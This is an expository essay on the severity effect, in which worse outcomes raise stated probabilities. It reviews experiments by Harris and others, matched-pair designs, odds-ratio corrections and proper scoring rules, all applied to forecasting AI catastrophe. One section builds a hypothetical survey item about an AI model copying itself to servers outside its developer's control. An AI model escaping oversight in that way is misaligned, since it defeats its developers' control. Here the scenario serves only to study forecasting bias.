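# Separating Judged Probability from Outcome Severity in Risk Forecasts

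## What the severity effect is and what it would mean to remove it

A risk forecast covers how likely an event is and how bad it would be if it happened. People often give an event a higher probability when its consequences are worse, even though the evidence about its likelihood is the same. Psychologists call this the severity effect. In principle, a person can judge probability and severity separately, since a 5% chance of heavy rain is the same chance whether the rain would spoil a picnic or flood a town. The effect can distort any forecast later used to weigh a harm against the cost of preventing it. It is a particular worry for forecasts of catastrophe from artificial intelligence (AI), where the possible harm is extreme and there is no past record to check the probability against.

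The simplest example is an experiment described in *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (Harris, 2009). Participants read about a farmer who had bought more than a thousand apple trees and saw a picture of the orchard, with each tree shown as a coloured cell. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. They estimated the chance that the farmer's daughter, picking at random, would take an apple from a yellow tree. Some participants were told that the bad apples were sour, and others that they were fatally poisonous. Everyone saw the same pictures, so the right answer did not depend on the story, but the participants told about poison gave higher estimates. *Estimating the probability of negative events* (Harris, Corner and Hahn, 2009) also reports this result.

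A person's *judged probability* is how likely they believe an event to be. Their *stated probability* is the number they report, which may differ. *Severity* is how bad the outcome would be if it happened. The *severity effect* is a rise in stated probability caused by the badness of the outcome rather than by evidence about its likelihood. Experimenters measure it by the *severity gap*, the difference between the probabilities people state for a severe outcome and an equally likely mild one. If people state an average of 20% for the mild outcome and 24% for the severe one, the gap is four points.

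A forecaster has a *stake* in an event if they gain or lose anything from the event itself, apart from payment for the forecast. This is different from severity. In the orchard experiment, the severity was high, but the participants had no stake because none of them had a child at risk. A participant who will get an electric shock if the event happens has a stake, although the harm is small. Someone forecasting human extinction has a stake in an event that is also severe.

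### Belief and report

Severity could raise the judged probability, the stated probability, or both. Suppose two engineers each put the chance of a dam failing this decade at 15%. Anna believes the chance is 5% but says 15% because she wants the owners to repair the dam. Ben has spent a month picturing the flood and has come to believe 15%. Severity has raised both answers, but a remedy that works on one engineer may not work on the other. Paying them for accuracy gives Anna a reason to say 5%, but gives Ben no reason to change his answer, since he already reports what he believes. Asking them to go through the evidence again may lower Ben's estimate, but Anna will still say 15% because she wants the dam repaired.

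Harris divides estimation into gathering evidence, forming an internal estimate and reporting it. In the orchard experiment, severity is very unlikely to have affected the gathering of evidence, because people could see the picture while they answered. That is a strength of the experiment, but people making forecasts about AI do not have all the evidence in front of them. Someone who dreads a catastrophe may read a lot about how one could happen and very little about how it might not, and then judge that reading fairly. The psychologists Bar-Hillel and Budescu, whom Harris quotes, called the optimistic version of this "an unbiased evaluation of a biased body of evidence".

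Whether severity changes the internal estimate or only the report is harder to settle. Harris thinks it probably changes the estimate, based partly on a bargaining experiment by Bottom and Paese. Pairs of participants negotiated the price of a used truck, and each wrote down a guess at the other's limit. The guesses erred in the guesser's favor, even though opponents never saw them and participants had nothing to gain by distorting them. When they learned the real limits, some participants decided that their opponents were lying. Participants therefore seem to have believed their guesses. But the guesses concerned a price rather than a probability, and they were too hopeful rather than too fearful, so the experiment is indirect support at best.

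There is better evidence that severity can affect how people report a probability. In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) gave weather forecasters in Southeast Asia the numerical likelihood of an impact, such as flooding, and asked them to choose a warning category from very low to high likelihood. The forecasters tended to choose higher categories for impacts they considered more severe. Since they had already been given the likelihood, severity probably affected mainly how they reported it.

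In the main study, when the experimenters switched the impacts between minor and severe, the likelihood category changed in Indonesia and Vietnam but not detectably in Malaysia or the Philippines. The forecasters may also have been judging the number against how often such an event usually happens, since a 40% chance of something rare can reasonably count as "likely".

A shift in the report need not be deliberate, either. When Liefgreen and colleagues described the two strategies openly and asked which one the forecasters would use, only 17% to 32%, depending on the country, chose to raise the likelihood for a severe impact. Their answers had no detectable relation to what they had just done. So Anna may not be typical. Many people could be inflating their reports unintentionally, and asking them to be honest would not correct that.

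### Caution as an explanation

The leading explanation is that the severity effect is a form of caution. Weber (1994), in *From Subjective Probabilities to Decision Weights*, gives the example of a patient whose doctor mentions "a slight chance" of skin cancer. The patient has to turn those words into a number, which may be too high or too low. An overestimate leads to some worry and a few unnecessary check-ups, but an underestimate may lead the patient to skip the check-up that would have caught the tumour. When errors in one direction do more harm than errors in the other (an *asymmetric loss function*), it makes sense to lean towards the less harmful error.

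How far to shift the estimate can be calculated. Suppose someone is unsure how often a type of accident happens and considers every frequency from 0 to 20% equally plausible. They must report one number, and they receive a penalty for each percentage point of error. If the penalty per point is the same for overestimates and underestimates, the best report is 10%, the middle of the range.

Now suppose the penalty is three units for each point of underestimation and one unit for each point of overestimation. Raising the report slightly adds one unit of penalty per point if the true frequency is below it, and removes three if the true frequency is above it. Raising it therefore lowers the expected penalty until the true frequency is three times as likely to be below the report as above it. This happens at 15%, where three quarters of the range is below the report and one quarter is above. The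 expected penalty there is 7.5 units, compared with 10 units for a report of 10%.

If the penalty is *u* for each point of underestimation and *o* for each point of overestimation, the best report is the value with a share *u*/(*u* + *o*) of the person's belief below it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, sets out the theory for forecasts of any numerical quantity. The best report is the median when the penalties per point are equal, another quantile when they are unequal, and the mean when the penalty is the squared error. Gneiting also points out that people who ask for a "best prediction" rarely say which of these they want. So the same person, with the same beliefs, can sensibly report either 10% or 15%.

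If a forecaster thinks the probability of a single accident is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 20%, their judged probability is 10%. A forecast of 15% adds five percentage points solely out of caution.

On this account, the size of the effect depends on how unsure the person is. Someone certain that the frequency is 10% has no reason to report another number, however unequal the costs. With the range of 0 to 20%, a cost ratio of 99 to 1 gives 19.8%, and no ratio gives more than 20%. If the range is 0 to 60%, a ratio of only 3 to 1 moves the report from 30% to 45%. If the account is right, forecasts of AI catastrophe are about the worst case for this effect, because severity is extreme and people's ranges can be very wide.

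Caution of this kind is not a mistake in a decision. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, describe a gamble that pays $10,000 with a probability of 1% and otherwise costs a dollar. Someone who accepts will nearly always lose the dollar, but accepting is still right and requires no distorted belief. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, show that if missing a real danger is *z* times as bad as a false alarm, someone who reliably picks the better option should act whenever the probability of danger exceeds 1/(1 + *z*). They also conclude that cautious behaviour alone cannot show what a person believes, because many combinations of belief and perceived harm from errors lead to the same act.

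The main reason to remove the severity effect is that it makes severity count twice, once in the forecast and again in the decision based on it. Suppose an official considers a missed disaster seven times as bad as a false alarm, so that action is worthwhile above a probability of 12.5%. If the forecaster judges the probability to be 10% and reports that, the official doesn't act. If the forecaster raises it to 15% out of caution, the official acts, even though the 12.5% threshold already accounts for severity. Liefgreen and colleagues argue similarly for keeping likelihood and severity separate, so that people with different thresholds can each apply their own. They add the fair reservation that perfectly calibrated forecasts are unrealistic, and that some protection against harmful under-warning can be rational while forecasts remain imperfect.

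The evidence for the account is decent. In Harris's experiments, severity raised probability estimates when somebody in the story could still act on the estimate, but not when nobody could control the outcome and an underestimate could do no harm. Harris argues that fear alone does not explain this pattern, because people tend to feel more fear when they have less control. Vosgerau (2010) proposed a rival theory in *How prevalent is wishful thinking*, attributing both optimism and pessimism to people mistaking their own excitement for a sign that the event is likely. De Molière and Harris tried to reproduce Vosgerau's results in 2016 and could not.

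The account also implies, as Weber states, that the effect should reverse where overestimates do more harm than underestimates. A red weather warning is expensive and disruptive, and Liefgreen and colleagues suggest that forecasters might give a slightly lower likelihood when it could trigger one. An AI researcher who expects ridicule for an alarming number is in a similar position.

### Rare events and noise

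Estimates of a rare disaster's probability can be too high for reasons unrelated to its severity. Suppose an event has a true probability of 1% and 100 people estimate it. Ninety say 1%, and the other ten, who misread the question or have no idea, say 50%. The mean is (90 × 1 + 10 × 50)/100 = 5.9%, nearly six times the true probability, while the median is still 1%. The mean would be the same whether the event was a plague or a lottery win.

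This happens because the scale has ends. A person who misjudges a 1% event can miss by one point downwards and by ninety-nine points upwards, so errors do not cancel. Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, note that error with no slant of its own will still push average estimates towards the middle of the scale, making rare events look commoner and common events look rarer. The overestimation of rare events is a familiar finding, and Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, name judgment error as one of its sources. It turns up in the orchard too. When fewer than 5% of the trees were bad, people put the chance at 13% on average even though the apples were merely sour. (The answer scale had only 21 points between 0 and 100%, which cannot have helped.)

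Outside the laboratory, severe events are usually also rare, so it is hard to tell whether people overestimate their probability because they are severe or because they are rare. In one set of data, radiographers overestimated the probability that a growth was a malignant tumour and not a harmless cyst. Severity could explain this, but malignant tumours were also the rarer finding, and Harris argues that ordinary overestimation of low frequencies would produce the same result. The same problem arises with weather forecasters who overestimate the chance of severe storms, and with forecasts of AI catastrophe. If a survey on AI catastrophe returns an average of 6%, nobody can tell from that figure how much of it reflects evidence, how much noise and how much dread.

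Harris and colleagues recommend testing for a severity effect by comparing two conditions that differ only in how bad the outcome is, rather than by checking answers against the truth. If noise raises the answers for the sour and poison outcomes equally, the gap between them is still zero.

Even then, it helps to look at more than the mean. Suppose a frightening story flusters people, so that twenty of the hundred, rather than ten, say 50%. The mean rises to 10.8% because a few more people give wild answers, but the median stays at 1% because the typical forecaster is unaffected. Using the median would remove the severity effect in that case, but not if the story moved everyone from 1% to 2%.

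### The opposite bias

People can also judge a bad outcome less likely because they don't want it, or a good one more likely because they do, which is called *wishful thinking*. Harris mentions Israeli football fans who still did this when betting on matches, even though betting rewards unbiased judgment.

Researchers dispute how common it is. Bar-Hillel and Budescu, by Harris's account, found it in only about 30% of some 1,300 judgments, and Harris's own four studies with desirable outcomes found no sign of it. Much of the older evidence came from asking people to rate their own risk of some misfortune against the average person's, on a scale from −3 to +3. Harris and colleagues show that such a scale can make a group look optimistic even when every member is right about their own risk. If 6% of people will get lung cancer and everyone knows their own future perfectly, the 6% might circle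 +3 and the other 94% only −1. The average would then be −0.76, which researchers would usually read as unrealistic optimism.

So the case for a general optimism bias is weaker than many people think. Still, forecasters of AI catastrophe may not all overestimate its probability. Some have money or careers that depend on AI going well, which could lower their estimates.

A technique that only lowers forecasts does not remove the severity effect. Suppose the evidence supports 10%, but fear has raised one forecaster's estimate to 15% and hope has lowered another's to 5%. Halving both estimates gives 7.5% and 2.5%. This brings the frightened forecaster closer to the evidence but moves the hopeful one further away, and it lowers their average from 10%, which was correct, to 5%.

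### Three tests for a design

A design here means any way of asking for a probability, or of scoring or paying for the answer, that is meant to deal with the severity effect. The obvious test of a design is whether it shrinks the severity gap. Measuring that gap in percentage points can mislead when probabilities are small, because going from 1% to 2% doubles the risk, while going from 40% to 41% barely changes it. *Log odds*, the logarithm of *p*/(1 − *p*), account for this difference, since the step from 1% to 2% is about seventeen times as long on that scale as the step from 40% to 41%.

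Closing the gap between the mild and severe answers can make a forecast less accurate. If the true probability is 10%, and the mild version gets 7% and the severe version 11%, lowering the severe answer to 7% would close the gap but move that answer further from the truth. Liefgreen and colleagues raise this problem when they ask whether a remedy should lower the answers for severe outcomes or raise the answers for mild ones.

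A design must also keep answers sensitive to real differences in likelihood. If everyone answered 5% to every question, the severity gap would disappear, but the answers would no longer reflect likelihood. Suppose people see one orchard with 2% bad trees and another with 20%. A good design brings the sour and poison answers together within each orchard and leaves the answers for the two orchards far apart. If the answers for the two orchards also move closer together, the design has removed information about likelihood along with the bias.

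Finally, the method has to be usable when the outcome is an AI catastrophe. Such an event may be decades away and has no precedent, and it could leave nobody to collect a payment or score the forecasts. It also has no obvious counterpart that is less severe but equally probable. In an experiment that uses a picture of an orchard, the experimenter can describe the fruit as sour instead of poisonous without changing the picture. But an AI accident that kills ten people is surely more probable than one that kills everybody, so if people give the two different probabilities, most of the difference may be good judgment.

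## Matched pairs of severe and mild outcomes

A *matched pair* is two questions with the same evidence about likelihood but outcomes of different severity, such as the sour and poisonous versions of the orchard. Matched pairs are the most direct way to measure the severity effect. The experimenter doesn't need to know the right answer, because any systematic difference between the answers must come from the outcome.

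### How the design works

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether severity changes people's estimates of the chance that a bridge cable will snap this year. She writes a page of inspection results, which every participant reads, and two versions of what would happen if the cable snapped. In the severe version, a lorry falls into the river and the driver dies. In the mild version, the lorry falls but nobody is in it, because lorries cross that bridge by remote control. She tosses a coin for each participant to decide which version they read, and asks everyone to estimate the chance that the cable snaps. She compares the two groups' average estimates.

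Assigning people to groups by coin toss matters because people use probabilities very differently. Two people may read the same page and come away equally worried, yet one says 10% and the other says 40%. Random assignment splits both kinds of people about evenly between the two groups.

The remote control also matters, because closing the bridge to traffic in the mild version would have prevented deaths but also reduced the weight on the cable. A lower estimate would then have been correct. Two versions match only if the difference in consequences gives no information about likelihood.

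Harris had a smaller problem of this kind. In the first orchard experiment, the poison story said that the farmer's daughter always played among the trees and often picked the apples, but the sour story didn't. The question was about one apple picked at random, so this detail shouldn't have affected the answer. But a hasty reader might have answered a different question, about whether the daughter would ever eat a bad apple. In a later experiment, Harris gave both stories the same contaminated pesticide and the same worried father, and the poison group still gave higher estimates.

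### Why each person sees one version

Suppose Clara sees the sour orchard and answers 12%. She then sees the same picture with the poison story, notices that the trees haven't changed, and answers 12% again to be consistent, whatever she would have said if she had seen only the poison story. The gap between her answers is zero. If she had seen the poison story first, she might have answered 16% both times. Severity would then have raised both answers, and the gap would still be zero.

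For this reason, Harris and colleagues gave each participant only one version in their 2017 experiments. The same example shows why asking a forecaster both questions may not solve the problem. The two answers will probably match, but both may be inflated.

Comparing separate groups gives only an average gap, so researchers can't tell which participants severity affected. Liefgreen and colleagues instead had each weather forecaster make 20 judgments, ten about severe impacts and ten about minor ones, so that the matches were harder to spot. They could then score each forecaster separately. In Vietnam 79% of forecasters gave higher likelihoods overall to the severe impacts, and in Indonesia 61% did. The shares in Malaysia and the Philippines were 52% and 47%, close to what random variation in people's answers could produce.

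### The orchard and the bomber

Harris ran the basic orchard experiment online three times. Each participant read one story and judged three pictures. In the first two experiments, the orchard had 2,236 trees, and less than 5%, half, or more than 90% of them were bad. The third experiment used new colours and changed the shares of bad trees to about 20%, 50% and 80%.

The poison group gave higher estimates in all three experiments. Judging from the test statistics, the average gap was about five percentage points in the first experiment, which had 73 people after exclusions, and about three points in the other two, which had 100 and 227. These effects are small, with the story accounting for 9% of the variation between people's answers in the first experiment, 4% in the second and 2% in the third. The share of bad trees had a far larger influence, so participants still paid attention to likelihood.

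When Harris tried a different story, the effect disappeared. A plane running low on fuel had to release its bomb, which would do no harm if it fell in a river but would explode if it fell on the surrounding land, which was either a crowded city or empty fields. People gave about the same probability in both cases, and they did so again when Harris drew a grid over the map to make it look more like the orchard. Both experiments are in Harris's thesis, but Harris and colleagues did not include them in their 2009 paper, so the effect looks more consistent in the paper than it was across the full set of experiments.

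The first bomber experiment had only 61 people after exclusions and could easily have missed a gap of three points. Harris suspected instead that it found no gap because nobody in the bomber story, including the pilot, could do anything about the outcome. The farmer, by contrast, could still keep his daughter out of the orchard, so an underestimate might lead to her death.

To test this, Harris gave 192 people the poison story and varied the farmer's options. Some participants read that he had no feasible way left to protect his daughter. Others read that he was deciding whether to put up an electric fence, which might itself hurt her, and that he wanted the estimate to help him decide. People who read about the fence gave estimates about three points higher on average, although there was no difference for the orchard where nearly every tree was bad. The fence story differed in two ways,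 either of which could have raised the estimates. The farmer could still act, and the participant's estimate would influence his decision.

Harris then varied the air force's control in the aircraft story, in which debris from training flights might fall on a town or on wasteland. When the air force was still considering the site and had asked for the estimate, people gave higher probabilities for the town than for the wasteland. When the air force had no other airspace to use, the estimates for the two did not detectably differ.

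This supports the idea that control matters, but less strongly than it might seem. A gap can be statistically significant in one condition but not in another even if its true size is the same in both, and Harris's direct test of the difference was not significant. Harris also tested for the exact pattern predicted, in which estimates are high only when the debris is both dangerous and avoidable. The answers fitted that pattern well, but they would also have fitted it fairly well if danger and control had each raised the estimates separately.

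### Excitement as an alternative explanation

Matched questions can also include a good outcome. If severity raises estimates because people are cautious, a very good outcome should have no such effect. But if people mistake their excitement for a sign that an event is likely, as Vosgerau proposed, good outcomes should raise estimates too.

Vosgerau reported four studies supporting this theory. In the first, arousal raised people's likelihood judgments. The next two traced the increase to people misreading their excitement, and found it for both desirable and undesirable events. The last found optimism and pessimism among football fans outside the laboratory. If the theory is right, a remedy for the severity effect would have to calm people down, and it should work equally well on hopeful and frightened forecasters.

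In *Conceptual and direct replications fail to support the stake-likelihood hypothesis*, De Molière and Harris (2016) repeated some of Vosgerau's experiments and tested the same idea in new ones. A statistical analysis combining the results favoured the conclusion that the effect does not exist.

De Moliere (2015), in *Interdependence of utility and probability estimates*, also measured the skin's electrical response, which increases when people are aroused, and found no evidence that arousal explained the severity effect. Power did seem to matter, since across four studies powerful participants gave higher probabilities to bad events and powerless participants did not. De Moliere linked this to control, because powerful people tend to feel they can influence what happens, and found support for the link by varying how controllable the event was.

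These failed replications are evidence against excitement as the cause of the severity effect, but not against the effect itself, which Harris and colleagues found again the following year using a modified version of one of Vosgerau's tasks.

### Dice, chemicals and a five-pound note

Participants in the orchard study had nothing to lose. In 2017, Harris and colleagues tested whether the effect of severity on judged probability depends on who suffers the harm, and whether it persists when people can lose real money.

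Researchers first gave two stories to 389 people in the United States, recruited online. In one story, participants imagined finding $100 in the street. A rich, rude stranger then proposed that they roll a die four times and hand over the money if at least two sixes came up. In the mild version, someone simply asked them to roll a die four times. In the other story, a container would fall somewhere on a map crossed by underground streams. It held either chemicals that would poison a city's water and kill thousands, or harmless material that would make the water taste very slightly different. Some participants imagined the events happening to themselves or their own city, and others to a student called Alex or a city in Europe.

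Participants gave higher probabilities in the severe versions. The data were 13 times as likely under a statistical model that included severity as under one that left it out. Who suffered made no detectable difference, so severity seems to affect people's estimates even when they have no stake in the event.

The two versions of the container story are better matched than the two versions of the dice story. In the severe dice story, a stranger proposes a bet. He probably thinks his chances are good, so a participant might reasonably take the offer as a hint that two sixes are fairly common. The mild version has no bet and therefore no such hint.

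The next experiment used real money. An experimenter approached 200 people on a university campus in London and put six counters of different colours in a bag, one of them red. The player would draw four times, putting the counter back after each draw. In the severe version, the player held a £5 note and would have to return it if they drew the red counter at least once. In the mild version, there was no money and drawing the red counter had no consequence. Half of the participants expected to play, and the other half answered on behalf of another player.

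People estimated the chance of drawing the red counter at 45.7% on average when £5 was at risk and 37.2% when nothing was. This 8.5-point gap is the largest described here, but it is very uncertain. Answers varied so much within each group (standard deviations of 25.7 and 23.1 points) that the data are compatible with a true gap of about 2 to 15 points.

It is also unclear how real the loss felt to participants. Many went to give the £5 back even after they had won, and seemed surprised that they could keep it. When the experimenters asked how much the result would affect them, people who were going to play gave no higher ratings than people who were not.

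Harris and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment with a more convincing gift. Participants who stood to lose money found the £5 in a sealed envelope, along with an official letter telling them it was now theirs. The researchers recruited 240 people and analysed the answers of 189. This time severity had no overall effect on the estimates. Among people who considered a £5 loss, those who would lose it themselves gave higher estimates than those answering for someone else, a difference that had not appeared in the earlier experiment.

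Most of the 51 people excluded had failed questions about who was playing and who would lose the money. The severe version had three of these questions and the mild version only one, so the rule was stricter for the severe group, which is a risk in an experiment that depends on random assignment. Harris and colleagues checked, and the results were much the same with everyone included. They attribute the difference between the two experiments to chance, because they have no other explanation and a combined analysis found no significant difference. That is reasonable, but chance may then also account for much of the 8.5-point gap.

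### Which group was closer to the truth

Dice and bags of counters have known odds, so we can calculate which group gave the better answer. The chance of missing the red counter on one draw is 5/6. The player puts each counter back, so the chance of missing it four times in a row is (5/6)⁴, or 48.2%, and the chance of drawing it at least once is 51.8%.

People with nothing at risk gave an average estimate of 37.2%, 14.6 points too low, while those with £5 at risk averaged 45.7%, 6.1 points too low. Both groups tended to underestimate how quickly four small chances add up, and the severity effect happened to offset part of that error in the £5 group. Lowering the £5 group's average to match the other group's, to remove the severity effect, would have more than doubled its error.

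With the dice, severity had the opposite effect on accuracy. The chance of no sixes in four throws is again 48.2%. The chance of exactly one six is 4 × (1/6) × (5/6)³, or 38.6%, because the six can come up on any of the four throws. That leaves 13.2% for two or more sixes. Participants' average estimate across all versions was 22.9%, which was already too high, so anything that raised their estimates made them less accurate.

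A severity gap therefore doesn't measure accuracy. Nobody knows the true probability of an AI catastrophe, so a researcher could measure the gap precisely and still not know whether closing it would make forecasts more accurate.

### Using the gap as a correction

Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some catastrophe at 5%, and a government adviser wants to remove the part of that estimate that comes from the catastrophe's severity. The adviser might try to use the gap measured in the counter experiment.

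Subtracting the 8.5 points from 5% gives −3.5%, which is impossible. Dividing by 1.23, the ratio of 45.7 to 37.2, gives 4.1%. Division always gives a possible answer, but it treats the two ends of the scale differently, so applying it to the chance that the catastrophe does *not* happen would give a different correction.

Using odds avoids both problems. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. The odds are 0.457/0.543, or 0.842, for the severe group and 0.372/0.628, or 0.592, for the mild group. The ratio of the first to the second, 1.42, is called the *odds ratio*. The odds of a 5% event are 0.05/0.95, or 0.0526. Dividing them by 1.42 gives 0.0370, which converts back to a probability of 3.6%. Dividing the odds by 1.42 is the same as subtracting 0.35 from the log-odds.

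So one experiment gives three corrected forecasts, and only one of them is obviously wrong. Correcting by an odds ratio always gives a valid probability, but people's judgments may not follow that rule. In the orchard experiments, Harris found that the gap in percentage points did not detectably differ between orchards with few bad trees and orchards with many. The same gap in points can be a different odds ratio, since a rise from 13% to 17% multiplies the odds by 1.37, while a rise from 50% to 54% multiplies them by only 1.17. If anything, the orchard results favour subtraction, even though it fails completely for a 5% forecast. None of these experiments tested events with a true probability well below 1%, where many extinction forecasts lie.

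Even with the right scale, the size of the correction would be a guess. Given the uncertainty in the 8.5-point gap, the odds-based correction could reasonably turn 5% into anything from about 2.7% to 4.7%. An adviser who used the envelope experiment would make no correction. Researchers and readers also tend to remember experiments with large gaps, so a correction based on a well-known result is likely to be too big.

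The gap may also be different for AI. Losing £5 is trivial next to human extinction, and forecasters are far less sure about AI than students are about six counters in a bag. On the caution account, both differences suggest a larger gap. But for an AI researcher who fears ridicule, the correction could go in the wrong direction. If De Moliere's results hold up, a minister or the head of an AI company may also show a severity effect that an ordinary survey respondent doesn't.

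Finally, a correction based on a group's average doesn't fit the individuals in it. Suppose severity doubles the odds stated by half of a panel and has no effect on the other half. Dividing everyone's odds by 1.4 leaves the first half's odds too high and makes the second half's too low. For these reasons, anyone correcting forecasts about AI should measure the gap with questions about AI, and preferably with similar forecasters.

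### A matched pair about AI

To build a matched pair, a researcher needs a single event that could lead to either a mild or a catastrophic outcome, such as an AI model copying itself to servers outside its developer's control. If the copy sits idle in the mild version and designs a deadly virus in the severe one, the severe version implies a more capable model, which may also be better at getting past security. A forecaster might then reasonably give a higher probability that the model copies itself in the severe version.

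A better pair keeps the model the same and changes something outside it. Every participant reads the same file about a fictional company, which describes its model, its security and the model's behaviour in past tests. They also read that if the model ever copied itself to outside servers, a fault would make the copy send a routine status request to every power station on the continent. In the mild version, the request has no effect. In the severe version, a flaw in the power stations' software makes the request shut them down for months, and hundreds of thousands of people die. Everyone then estimates the chance that the model copies itself to outside servers within two years, given the company's present security.

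The flaw is in the power stations, so it is not evidence about whether the model will escape. The words "with its present security" are included because a company facing a catastrophe would probably guard its model more closely, which would lower the true chance of escape. Without them, a participant could reasonably give the severe version a lower probability, and the researcher might mistake this for wishful thinking.

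The file should also explain that the company is deciding whether to pay for extra security and wants the estimate to help it choose, like the farmer deciding about his electric fence. The severity effect has appeared most clearly when somebody could still act, and people mostly make forecasts about AI so that somebody will act on them. A story in which nobody could act might produce no gap between the severe and mild versions, and that result would not carry over to real forecasts.

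Suppose the mild group's average is 12% and the severe group's is 15%, a gap of three points and an odds ratio of 1.29. If answers vary as much as they did in the counter experiment, a four in five chance of detecting that gap requires about 1,000 people per version, compared with about 130 for an 8.5-point gap. A researcher could recruit that many people from the public but would struggle to find that many specialists. Asking each person about several equally severe events would reduce the noise, much as Harris had each participant judge three orchards.

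Participants may also not see the mild version as mild. When Harris and colleagues asked how bad it would be if the city's water tasted very slightly different, participants gave it an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 7. Someone who has read about AI takeover may think of it as soon as the question mentions a model copying itself, whatever the question says about the power stations. Severity would then raise the answers in both groups, and the gap between them would understate its effect. The researcher can partly check for this by asking participants afterwards how bad the outcome would be and what they were imagining when they answered.

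### Why extinction has no match

Questions about human extinction and a lesser AI accident don't form a matched pair, because the lesser accident is more probable. Asking a separate group about each would be simpler, but comparing their answers can even give a result with the wrong sign. Suppose Dana thinks there is a 10% chance that a model escapes and that, if it does, it has a 20% chance of killing at least ten people and a 0.5% chance of killing everybody. Her probabilities are then 2% for the accident and 0.05% for extinction, and this 40-fold difference is reasonable. If dread raises her answer about extinction to 1%, that answer is twenty times too high by her own reasoning but still below 2%. A researcher who treated the two questions as a matched pair would find a gap of −1 point and conclude that Dana was optimistic.

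Splitting the forecast into steps helps with part of this. The probability that an escaped model kills everybody is the probability that a model escapes, multiplied by the probability that it then kills everybody. The power station experiment can measure how much severity affects the first number. If it suggests that severity raises people's answers from 12% to 15%, a forecast of 15% × 0.5%, or 0.075%, becomes 12% × 0.5%, or 0.06%. But if dread has also raised the second number tenfold, from 0.05% to 0.5%, this correction does not fix that.

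A researcher could add matched pairs for intermediate steps, such as whether engineers find the copy within a week, because the same failure to find it could have mild or terrible results. This doesn't work for the last step, whether everybody dies, because the severity is part of the event and there is no milder version with the same probability. That step also has the least evidence, so caution may well inflate its probability estimate the most.

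## Paying forecasters for accuracy

A matched pair can show that severity has raised a group's answers, but it doesn't give anyone a reason to lower them. Paying forecasters for accuracy is meant to provide that reason. Each forecaster states a probability and, once it is known whether the event happened, earns more the closer that probability was to the outcome. Forecasters should therefore expect to earn less if they state a number they don't believe.

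Some payment formulas reward forecasters for misreporting their beliefs. Suppose a water company pays a forecaster $1 for each percentage point she assigned to the outcome that occurs, so that a report of 30% earns $30 if the dam fails and $70 if it holds. If she believes the chance of failure is 30%, that report earns her $58 on average (0.3 × $30 + 0.7 × $70). Reporting 0% earns her $70 on average, because she gets nothing if the dam fails and $100 if it holds. She therefore maximizes her average pay by reporting 0%, as does anyone who thinks the dam will probably hold. Healy's *ExpEcon Methods*, a set of lecture slides updated in 2026, gives this formula as an example of one that does not reward truthful reports.

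### Why the quadratic score rewards the truth

A *proper scoring rule* is a payment formula that gives forecasters their highest expected payment when they report their judged probability. The best known is the quadratic score, which Brier introduced in 1950. The forecaster starts with *k* dollars and loses *k* times the square of the error, where the outcome counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who reports *r* therefore receives *k*[1 − (1 − *r*)²] if the event happens and *k*(1 − *r*²) if it doesn't.

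If the forecaster's judged probability is *p*, the expected loss is *k*[*p*(1 − *r*)² + (1 − *p*)*r*²]. This expands to *k*[*p* − 2*pr* + *r*²], or *k*[*p*(1 − *p*) + (*r* − *p*)²]. The forecaster cannot change *p*(1 − *p*), which reflects how uncertain the event is. But (*r* − *p*)² is zero when the report equals the belief and positive otherwise, so the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting *p*.

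An honest report doesn't earn much more than a moderately exaggerated one, though. With *k* at $100, someone who believes the risk is 10% expects to earn $91 by reporting 10% and $90 by reporting 20%. Misreporting by one percentage point lowers the expected payment by only a cent.

Many other proper rules exist, and each can be built from a curve that sags like a hanging chain above a line running from 0% to 100%. Each possible report has a tangent, the straight line that just touches the curve at that point. The tangent's height at 100% is the payment if the event happens, and its height at 0% is the payment if it doesn't. A forecaster who believes *p* and reports *r* expects to earn the height of *r*'s tangent at *p*. Each tangent lies below the curve except where it touches, so the forecaster expects to earn the most by reporting *p*. As *Proper and Optimal Scoring Rules for Risk-Averse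 Agents* (2026) recounts, Savage showed in 1971 that proper rules correspond to curves of this kind. The more sharply the curve bends at *p*, the more expected payment the forecaster loses by misreporting.

### When the forecaster gains from raising the alarm

Anna, the engineer, believes the probability is 5% but reports 15% to get the dam repaired. Suppose raising her report from 0% to 100% would be worth *c* dollars to her, with smaller increases worth proportionally less. If she believes *p* and reports *p* + *d*, she gains *cd* from the higher report and loses *kd*² in expected payment. Her net gain, *cd* − *kd*², is greatest when *d* = *c*/(2*k*), so she reports *p* + *c*/(2*k*).

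If each extra percentage point is worth $50 to Anna, *c* is $5,000. With *k* at $25,000, she adds ten points and reports 15%. To bring her down to 6%, the water company must raise *k* to $250,000. With *k* at $100, which is closer to what a survey might offer, she would add as much as the scale allows and report 100%. (The owners would stop believing her well before that, so in practice she would probably stop sooner.)

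Doubling the payment therefore only halves the exaggeration. Someone who thinks a higher number could persuade a government to prevent a catastrophe may have a *c* too large for any research budget to match. For an AI researcher who fears ridicule, or whose company would suffer from an alarming forecast, *c* is negative and the report is too low. Doubling the payment halves this distortion too.

The quadratic score handles small probabilities poorly because the exaggeration it allows, *c*/(2*k*), doesn't depend on *p*. An extra percentage point turns 0.1% into 1.1%, an elevenfold exaggeration. The logarithmic score, which pays *k* times the logarithm of the probability given to what happened, distorts small probabilities much less. Under that rule, the forecaster's best report satisfies *r* − *p* = (*c*/*k*)*r*(1 − *r*). With *c*/*k* at 0.02, the ratio that adds one point under the quadratic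 score, a belief of 0.1% leads to a report of 0.102%. But a forecaster who reports 0.1% loses nearly seven times *k* if the event happens, and that money would be hard to collect after a catastrophe.

Ben, the other engineer, believes his 15%, so he reports it at any value of *k*.

### When the event changes what money is worth

A forecaster can also misreport without wanting to influence anyone. Suppose Elena believes that the dam has a 10% chance of failing, and half of her wealth is an uninsured house below it. The water company offers her a small payment under the quadratic score. Reporting a probability above 10% would earn her more if the dam failed and less if it held. She would need the money more if it failed, so she can overreport to insure herself slightly against a flood.

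The amount she adds follows from the score. Raising the report slightly from *r* increases her payment by 2*k*(1 − *r*) per unit if the dam fails and reduces it by 2*kr* per unit if the dam holds. Each change counts in proportion to its probability and to her *marginal utility* in that outcome, meaning how much one more dollar would then be worth to her. She stops where the two sides balance:

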